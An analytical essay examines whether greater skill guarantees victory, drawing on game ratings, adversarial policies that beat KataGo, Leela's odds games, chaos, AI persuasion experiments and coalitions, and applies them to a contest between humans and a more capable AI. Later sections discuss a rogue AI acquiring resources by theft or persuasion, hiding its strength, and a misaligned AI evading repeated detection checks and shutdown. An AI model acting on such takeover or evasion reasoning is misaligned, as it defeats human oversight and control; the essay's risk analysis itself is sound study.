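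Elo's figure is more useful to a forecaster. In these pools, the higher-rated program was less likely to win in between 7 and 29 percent of pairings. The share is likely to be smaller among human players, because strategies sampled for an experiment probably vary more than people who play seriously.

### Spinning tops

One set of results in that study came from 20 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The top seven formed a clean ranking, the next twelve belonged to one large cycle, and the last lost to all the others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) had already proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people enjoy have this structure. In their comparison, the height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. It is narrow at the bottom, because there are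 few ways to lose to everyone, widest in the middle, and narrow again near the best play.

The middle is wide because players of moderate skill can have very different styles, and each style does well against certain opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are much like Cauwet's number-spelling Go players, except that a prearranged list decides who wins. Nobody plays this way, so the proof doesn't show that a tournament player will meet such a cycle.

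To measure the shape, the researchers sampled about 1,000 programs per game, varying how far each program looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. They found an equilibrium, which may be a mix of several programs, and called the programs in it the first layer. Then they removed that layer and repeated the process on the rest until no programs remained. The number of programs in a layer is its width. All the tested games that people play for fun, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small-board Go, showed the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, a game that theorists invented, the layers kept getting wider towards the top.

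Records of human games are consistent with this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cyclic play at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the same overall pattern in online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

If this holds in general, a rating should be most trustworthy near the top, where fewer styles remain and results depend mostly on skill. But each layer beats the ones below it only as a group, when its members are mixed in the best proportions, so a single strong strategy may still lose to a single weak one. "Near the top" also means close to unbeatable play, and a program can be far better than every human without being close to that.

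### A weak program that beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's neural network, which it could do for any position without access to the network's internals.

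The first adversary exploited a quirk in scoring by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring. KataGo's network misjudges whether such a group is safe, and the adversary slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

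Examining more positions per move helps KataGo, but not enough. It is already much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining ten million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

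The adversary's score of 97.3 percent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points on Elo's curve, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, so the cycle includes both very strong and very weak players. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the expectation that play becomes more transitive as skill rises. It also bears on Regan's claim that a top chess engine would score at least 10 percent against any opponent, because KataGo, playing at a superhuman setting, scored under 3 percent against the adversary.

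Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, about 14 percent of what KataGo's own training had used. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the method against several other strong programs.

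Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also mention a separate team that attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90 percent of games when the replica didn't look ahead and 65 percent when it searched 800 positions per move.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer network searching only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

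Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked KataGo networks that had continued the special training. They also ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then teaching KataGo to beat it. They built a new program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design had caused the weakness. In the next table, each program searches 65,536 positions per move. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

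| Defended program | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 network | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer program | 78% |

All four adversaries used rings, though of different shapes. The differences are trivial to a person, and a novice can learn to avoid every version. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

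The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. One new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the nine-round version of KataGo, beat that version in 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding new adversaries took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist known ones. Enough rounds might therefore eventually protect KataGo from new adversaries, but so far the side that adapted last has usually won.

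The transformer result suggests that the network's design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. KataGo's developer commented on a repost of *Beyond the Board* that the ring attacks on the transformer and on the nine-round program are versions of one weakness, so their particular shapes don't matter much.

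### Go in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. He had studied the program for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the deciding game he played calmly for territory, which sounds like ordinary strong Go rather than the ring attack. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo* (2026) reports that KataGo had never lost an unofficial match to a professional given that head start.

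A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion, claimed during a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", making messy, apparently senseless moves until the program goes wrong. He said this can work even when the program gets nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the claim but no test of it. The claim fits what Pelrine did. Ke Jie also believes he could have beaten AlphaGo this way, but that can't be tested in practice because DeepMind never released the program.

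The KataGo project added support for transformer networks in 2026, and its developers expect them to play more strongly with the same computing. Tseng's transformer had the same weakness, so greater strength alone is no reason to think the problem is gone. Nobody seems to have published how often a retrained adversary beats the 2025 and 2026 networks.

### An average over a pool

A rating averages over a whole pool of opponents, so one rare opponent hardly affects it. If KataGo played 999 games against equally strong programs for each game against the adversary, its losses to the adversary would lower its rating by less than one point, even though the adversary wins nearly every time. KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, and they knew of nobody who had used the weakness before.

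A rating therefore predicts results well when the next opponent resembles the previous ones. It is much less reliable when the opponent has practised against a copy of the player, especially if the player can't change in response. Libratus's nightly repairs removed some of this advantage, but the version of KataGo that the adversary trained against stayed the same.

Pelrine would presumably have lost almost every ordinary game against that KataGo bot. But after studying the adversary's games, Pelrine won more than nine in ten without becoming much better at Go.

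## How large a starting handicap cancels a skill gap

A weaker player can ask for a head start. In chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, which is routine between players of different ranks. The handicap at which the two sides score equally measures the gap between them in pieces or stones.

A handicap can measure skill gaps that ratings can't. An amateur who loses every normal game to an engine can still find the handicap at which he scores about half, usually within a few dozen games. Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo suggests that the gap at the top of Go is roughly two stones, though three games are weak evidence. The measurement fails when one side knows a specific weakness in the other's play, as when Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won.

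### Stockfish without a rook

titotal, the amateur who estimated the odds against Carlsen, tried this with Stockfish 14. At a rating of about 1100, titotal put the chance of winning a normal game at 1 in 1.3 million. Chess players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so each side starts with 39 points. These are the results from titotal's experiment:

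| Stockfish starts without | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a rook | 14% | 2% |
| both bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| the queen | 30% | 90% |

Two bishops therefore made up for a rating gap of more than 2,400 points. But Stockfish isn't built for such games. A reader rated about 2100 on Lichess commented under titotal's essay that he had beaten Stockfish 16 at rook odds on his first try. He lost badly to LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela Chess Zero made for playing without a queen.

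### Engines built to play a piece down

An ordinary engine picks moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every line loses against perfect play, so its search gives little basis for choosing between moves, and it may trade pieces until the opponent has an easy win.

Suppose an engine is a rook behind, which is worth five pawns, and has two moves. A quiet move keeps it five pawns behind. A sacrifice leaves it six pawns behind if the opponent finds the one good reply, and level otherwise. An ordinary engine plays the quiet move. But if a human opponent finds the reply only 60 percent of the time, the sacrifice leaves the engine 3.6 pawns behind on average, and level four times in ten. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with the difference between equilibrium and exploitative play in rock-paper-scissors.

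The Leela developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as a weaker player. Sadler, the grandmaster who wrote about the engine finals, found that contempt suited odds games, where the engine often does well to sacrifice more pawns and keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. The ordinary neural network still had trouble with unfamiliar positions. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), it seemed to evaluate positions with missing bishops as if the bishops were still there.

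The developers then trained a network specifically for odds games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated some of the training games, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that in these games a Leela network starts a piece down against a network that imitates human play. The two never swap sides, so the new network learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other. Early versions trained on about 100,000 games and later ones on more than 400,000.

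*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that searching more positions per move made the engine stronger at odds only up to a limit, about 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Searching beyond that could make it weaker. It began to play like a normal engine, presumably because a deep search finds the reply that defeats each trick. The paper's method keeps the opponent's expected replies at a human level however long the search runs, and it added about 150 rating points against people online.

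### Formal matches

The table lists organised matches at a single-piece handicap, with wins, draws and losses given for Leela. The first three results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The last comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Match | Opponent's FIDE rating | Leela lacks | Thinking time | Wins | Draws | Losses | Leela's score |
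|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | about 2690 | a knight | rapid and blitz | 2 | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 2687 | a knight | rapid and blitz | 6 | 7 | 1 | 68% |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 2473 | a knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 1 | 5 | 2 | 44% |
| Jerusalem club, November 2025 | 2166 on average | a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 | 71% |

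Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara played the ordinary network with its contempt setting on, and Liang played the specially trained one. In games with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move (3+2), Navara scored 75 percent and Liang 20 percent. On Elo's curve, that is a difference of about 430 points in nine months, though it rests on only 16 games. Liang did much better in his four slower games, winning one and drawing three.

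Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, according to the Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress). After the first day the operators raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, and Leela scored 3 points to Benjamin's 2 in the remaining five games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, thought the improvement might be a coincidence. The draws understate Benjamin's advantage, because in two late games he repeated moves from a better position to protect his lead.

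The Jerusalem event offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Against the nine titled players, it won nine games, drew five and lost three. At rook odds, nobody beat it with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 percent, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. Most of the rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, so their ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

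### Casual games and a prize challenge

Most of the data come from unrated online games, where the scores are more lopsided. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman won 2, drew 2 and lost 14 games against the engine Lc0 at knight odds, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at the same odds, with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14 to 2, which McShane (2025) also reports in *Man and machine*. Before that, players in the world top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version of the engine, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025).

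Nakamura expected a rook to make much more difference than a knight, but he lost the rook-odds match to Leela too, by 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). At queen odds, with one minute for the whole game and no extra time, Leela won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. That is a score of 81 percent from a starting position that is lost under perfect play.

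Casual results probably overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to something harder while people who keep losing carry on, and that players copy the bot's fast pace. A commenter there adds that people may resign early because they can easily get a rematch. Results can also understate the bots' strength, because a determined player can practise against a bot that never adapts. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes using trial and error to find a sharp opening that beat the knight-odds bot.

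A prize challenge in early 2026 avoided some of these problems by admitting only identified, titled players. Leela played without its queen and its opponents without a knight, and $300 went to the first person to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and titled players played more than 400 further games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, came out ahead, with a total score of 20 to 14. That is only about one standard deviation above an even score, so it doesn't establish that he is stronger than Leela at those odds.

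### The opponent's rating and the clock

The next table gives the approximate FIDE rating at which an opponent would score 50 percent. The bullet and queen-odds blitz figures come from the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and the others from the Leela project.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent's thinking time | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2600 |
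| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2000 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 2900 |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 2600 |
| Queen | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 2350 |
| Queen | 1 minute + 1 second | 2550 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Nakamura's level |

Some rows rest on very few games. Benjamin's eight games at knight odds imply a figure near 2430, and the 2600 listed for those odds depends on later improvements and a single win over an International Master. The 2000 listed for two knights is the project's guess, made after five games that implied less than 1850.

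An opponent can compensate for a lower rating with more time. When Leela gives rook odds, the project's own comparison puts its performance rating at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. The project concludes that slow chess is worth about 600 points to a person, more than the usual estimate of 500. But the blitz opponents were top grandmasters, while the slow ones averaged 2166. Leela often lets weaker players draw by repetition, so its performance rating depends on whom it plays. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance was 2417, which cuts the difference to about 490.

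In the invented example used earlier for skill ceilings, the engine gains 2.6 pawns a game on the grandmaster, so it would roughly break even if it started 2.6 pawns behind. A perfect player could give him only 0.4 pawns more, because he loses three pawns a game through mistakes. An odds engine can overcome a larger handicap by steering towards positions in which he loses more than three, and extra thinking time helps him by reducing his mistakes.

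In 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project also estimated an exchange rate of about 70 rating points per point of material, counting a knight as 3 and a rook as 4.6. The slow-chess rows don't fit this, since raising the handicap from a knight to a rook is worth 200 rating points for 1.6 points of material, or 125 per point. The first knight is worth far more, roughly 1,000 rating points, judging by Leela's strength in normal chess, which is about equal to Stockfish's and above 3600 on engine lists. Engine and FIDE ratings are on different scales, but the gap is large enough to rule out a single exchange rate.

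### Resources outside chess

titotal's experiment is a chessboard version of Timothy B. Lee's objection that a rogue AI would start far poorer than its opponents. It supports Lee in one respect, because a large enough head start beats any engine. An engine left with only its king can't win at all, since a lone king can't give checkmate. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat Leela when it lacked both bishops and both knights, after about nine attempts. He did it by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few moves left that he could check each one.

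The Leela results also weaken the objection because people kept underestimating how large a handicap skill could overcome. According to *Search-contempt*, even the best engines before 2023 couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds. An estimate of the break-even handicap based on those engines would have been far too low. So a head start that looks decisive against today's systems may not be decisive against a system that has learned to exploit its opponents' mistakes.

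Neither result converts into a real-world figure, because nobody knows how many pawns an army or a bank account is worth. Humanity's head start over a newly built AI would be many times larger than the 30 percent that titotal had at queen odds, but it might also be easier to lose. A chess player can recover material only by capturing pieces or promoting a pawn. Outside chess, money and equipment change hands through trade, theft and persuasion, so an AI could begin with almost nothing and acquire resources that people held at the start. People can also take resources away, for instance by freezing accounts or switching off computers, though much depends on whether they notice the transfers early enough.

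Leela's general chess strength didn't by itself make it good at playing with a material handicap. The ordinary network lost to Navara, deeper search made its play worse, and most of the improvement came after hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of human players. An AI facing much richer opponents would likewise need a good model of the mistakes they make. It couldn't replay a conflict with a government 400,000 times, but it might get plenty of practice at parts of one, such as persuading a single person or breaking into a computer.

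## Which real contests would make a more capable AI's success less certain

Starting resources, hidden information and exploitable weaknesses affect wars, elections and business rivalries much as they affect games. Real contests also differ from chess because parts of the world are chaotic, third parties can take sides, the rules are loose, and either side may be able to choose when to fight. Some of these features would protect people from a more capable AI, others would help the AI, and a few could do either.

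### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. After a time called the prediction horizon, the errors are so large that even the cleverest forecaster does no better than someone who uses only the long-run averages.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the horizon for the three round bumpers near the top of a pinball table. He assumes that the table is flat and frictionless, that the bumpers are perfect disks with a radius R of 2 cm and are at least L = 5 cm apart, and that the ball bounces off them without losing speed.

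The ball rarely heads straight for the centre of a disk. Let b be the distance by which its path misses the centre, and θ the angle between the path and the line from the centre to the point of impact. Then

b = R sin θ

Now take two balls whose paths differ by a tiny distance db. They hit the disk at angles that differ by db/(R cos θ). Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the angle between the two outgoing paths is twice that difference. By the time the balls have travelled 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

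2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 × db

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres. After 12 bounces, that error grows to at least 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre might miss the disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict where the ball will go for more than 12 bounces.

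Extra precision extends the horizon very little. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces, and one who places it a million times more precisely can follow it for only about nine more. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the same point about chaotic systems in general, with the weather as its main example. After about ten days, the best simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

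Chaos makes the stronger side's success less certain when the result depends on events too far ahead to predict. If a landing three weeks from now will succeed only in calm seas, both commanders have to gamble on the weather, so chance plays a larger part in the result.

Suppose every question in a forecasting tournament lies beyond the horizon, so the true chance is always 50 percent. A forecaster who says 60 percent each time is only 10 points off and, as mentioned earlier, has about a 16 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions.

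Now suppose the better forecaster knows that the true chance of each event is 90 percent, while the other still says 60. A common scoring rule penalizes each forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). Under that rule, the better forecaster is ahead after just five questions 92 percent of the time. An AI's advantage in forecasting would therefore depend heavily on how many of the questions could still be forecast more accurately.

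### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it away from the disks, where they can't predict its path. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, but his calculation limits only how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, not how high they can score. A player who can always return the ball to the flippers doesn't need to predict its twelfth bounce.

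Feedback can also control the ball among the disks. If a machine could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it to within a tenth of a millimetre of its planned path, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre by the next disk. The machine would then nudge the ball again, so the error would never get near 2 cm. A thermostat corrects for changes in the weather in the same way. The rules of pinball don't allow such a machine, but few contests outside games have rules like that.

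Another reply is that chaos limits people too. They can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead, yet they fly through it every day and dominate every other species. Chaos would stop an AI from outsmarting people only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth using, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress. This seems to answer the claim that chaos makes superintelligence harmless. But it leaves open how many useful patterns remain, so it gives no estimate of how often an AI would win.

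To steer a chaotic system, the AI also needs access to it, good sensors and a way to act quickly. It has to keep acting, because the effect of a single nudge soon becomes unpredictable. Its opponents may be steering too, and if they can correct a disturbance as fast as the AI can cause it, they may hold their position with much less intelligence than the AI has. Chaos therefore protects better against a plan made once and left to run than against an opponent who keeps steering.

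### Persuading one person and persuading a hundred

People may be partly chaotic themselves. According to Heninger and Johnson, single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the whole brain magnifies atom-sized disturbances into different decisions. They suggest that if it does, a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate, because it couldn't predict how they would respond to what it said.

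A persuader can succeed on average without predicting individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

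The middle column shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with the control group. The last column shows the AI's lead over those persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
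| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

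The AI's lead came from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of such claims predicted how persuasive each group was, and true claims were no more persuasive than false ones. So which side is more persuasive depends on the format, much as a grandmaster's chances against Leela depend on the time control.

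The result of a single conversation is still hard to predict. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, about 16 percentage points more than among those who talked to a person. If an AI and a human persuader each talk to one such opponent, a rough calculation gives a 33 percent chance that only the AI succeeds and a 16 percent chance that only the human does. Otherwise, both succeed or both fail. If those cases count as draws, the AI's expected score is about 0.58, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 60 points. But if each talks to 100 opponents, the AI converts more people about 99 percent of the time.

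In another experiment, the AI also raised more money for the charity Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for it for seven years. After talking to the AI or a canvasser, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to people if it needed their lasting support rather than a single vote or payment.

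The experiments also favoured the AI in some ways. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and the persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than a debater. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI first has to reach its audience, and that messaging services may become stricter about who can use them.

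### Rules that leave room for new moves

Supporters of the chess argument think that the lack of fixed rules outside games favours the more intelligent side. *Rich domain*, a short entry in a collection of essays on advanced AI, defines the kind of contest they have in mind. A domain is rich, relative to the people studying it, if it has too many strategies for them to search for the best ones and they don't know enough about how it works to rule out particular events or goals. The entry's examples, from narrow to rich, are tic-tac-toe, chess and Go when the players can only make legal moves, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

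Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because the players are physical beings in a room. In Yudkowsky's example, a perfect player can do better than a draw if it can use its circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a chess game, such as moving the pieces while the opponent looks away, or tampering with the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

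Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI could use facts its opponents don't know. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run river water over its walls, but wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that in such cases people may be unable to put a low upper limit on the AI's success.

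These essays show that people can't be sure the AI will fail, but not that it will probably succeed. Even without a low upper limit on its chance of success, that chance could still be small. The essays are also thought experiments, and the list of ways to win at chess comes from an unfinished draft.

Open rules also help whoever is stronger at the new kind of contest they allow. People currently have more money for bribes and more ability to use physical force than any computer does. If a chess player may use force, an engine's rating no longer predicts the winner. Open rules make the AI's success more certain only if its advantage carries over to most of the things the two sides might do.

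### Slow experiments and missing data

People who doubt that intelligence is so powerful outside games often argue that success also depends on other things. Existing knowledge isn't enough to answer some questions, so somebody has to run an experiment. Experiments take time, materials and equipment, and physical laws limit how fast cells grow or concrete sets. More intelligence will hardly speed up a project that is held up by something else.

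Suppose a project needs two years of thinking followed by eight years of experiments. A machine that did the thinking instantly would still need eight years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. Moderna, for example, designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but testing and production took most of the rest of the year, so a faster designer could have saved about two days at most.

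Heninger and Johnson add a more basic limit. A superintelligence might have little room to outperform people at tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no intelligence can do them well, such as predicting the weather a month ahead.

Thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. If the AI chose its experiments well enough to need only half of them, the project would take four years instead of ten. It could take less if the AI ran many of them at once. Some delays, such as those for vaccine trials, exist to protect people, and an AI that didn't care about safety could skip them.

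An AI's opponents would face the same physical limits, including the wait for experimental results, and the AI only has to do better than they do to win. Slow experiments are therefore a better defence against a sudden victory than against a gradual one. They give people time to notice what the AI is doing, but this helps only if someone is monitoring it.

### Several parties and coalitions

Chess has two players, but many contests have more, and the weaker players can combine against the strongest. If three people divide a prize by majority vote and hold three, two and two votes, any two can outvote the third, so the person with three votes has no more power than the others. If that person held five votes, the other two would have no power. In this example, a lead in votes gives no extra power until the leader has more votes than everyone else combined.

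Having several rivals makes a favourite's success less certain, even if they don't form a coalition. In the strength model behind Elo's formula, a player with 10 to 1 odds against each of ten equal rivals beats any one of them 91 percent of the time. If all eleven compete for a single prize, the natural extension of the model divides the favourite's strength by the total, 10/(10 + 10), so she wins only half the time, though she is still far more likely to win than any other player.

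How much a coalition gains depends on whether its members' strengths add up. Votes, money and soldiers add up fairly well, but ten amateurs who discuss every chess move are still likely to play only about as well as the best of them. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet and had strong young players to advise them. If a contest with an AI were mainly about ideas, having many people might not help the human side much.

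Pluribus beat five poker professionals at a time, but this is weak evidence that a more capable AI would beat opponents who cooperate. Poker's rules forbid players to work together, so the professionals never formed the kind of coalition that would have threatened Pluribus most.

Coalitions are also hard to form. If ten countries all have to join and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so in time, all ten will join only about 11 percent of the time. The leader can make this harder by offering one of them a better deal, which an AI that is good at persuasion might also be good at. It might also hide its strength so that nobody sees a reason to combine against it. Other AIs might join the coalition or side with the leader.

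Coalitions would protect people best if the AI's strength was visible, its lead was moderate and its rivals already trusted each other. They would no longer protect people once the AI was stronger than all its potential opponents combined.

### One attempt or many

Meeting repeatedly helps the better side when the results are added up, as the poker figures showed, but other scoring rules have very different effects. A favourite who wins 60 percent of single contests has a 68 percent chance of winning most of a series of five. If she needs only one win, her chance is 99 percent, and if she must win all five, it is 8 percent.

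A defender often has to win every time. If a bank stops each attack with probability 0.95, it stops all of 50 attacks with probability

0.95^50 = 0.077

or about 8 percent. The attackers, who need to succeed only once, have a 92 percent chance even though they fail 19 times in 20. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50, the bank would have to stop each one with probability 0.998. On the logistic curve, that takes the rating gap from about 510 points to about 1,070.

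It isn't obvious whether an AI would be the attacker or the defender. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people could align AI, meaning make its goals match theirs, if they had 100 years and unlimited retries, but he expects that they will have to succeed on the "first critical try". On this view people are the defenders, and they lose if they fail once. But an AI secretly working against its developers would also be a defender, because it would have to avoid detection every time. If it had a 95 percent chance of escaping notice at each of 50 checks, it would have only an 8 percent chance of staying hidden through all of them.

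The 8 percent figure holds only if the contests are independent, and they seldom are. If the bank has one serious flaw, it may stop every attacker who doesn't know about the flaw and none who do, just as KataGo beat nearly everyone until somebody discovered the ring attack. In the extreme case, where the same hidden fact decides all 50 attacks, the bank's chance of stopping them all is still 95 percent.

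Learning helps the defender as well. If the bank's chance of failing starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth after every attack, it has about a 60 percent chance of surviving all 50. And a failed attack can end the attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the police catch it after one in five of its failures. It then eventually succeeds with probability

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21

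which is far below 92 percent. Anyone who could detect failed attempts and shut the attacker down would remove most of the benefit of repetition. An AI with many copies might recover part of it, because the loss of one copy need not end the others' attempts, unless people responded by shutting down all of them.

### Choosing the contest

Poker professionals earn a living partly by finding weak opponents. Outside games, a stronger side can sometimes do something similar by waiting until conditions suit it or attacking the least protected target. It will then succeed more often than you would expect from its average strength.

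The stronger side also wants less luck in the contest, while the weaker side wants more. Suppose the stronger side expects to finish one standard deviation ahead, which gives it an 84 percent chance of winning. If it can halve the spread of results, for instance by making the contest longer and more routine, its chance rises to 98 percent. If the weaker side can double the spread, the stronger side's chance falls to 69 percent. Increasing the spread can help the weaker side even if it also widens the expected gap. If doubling the spread made the gap half as large again, the stronger side would win 77 percent of the time, which is still less than 84.

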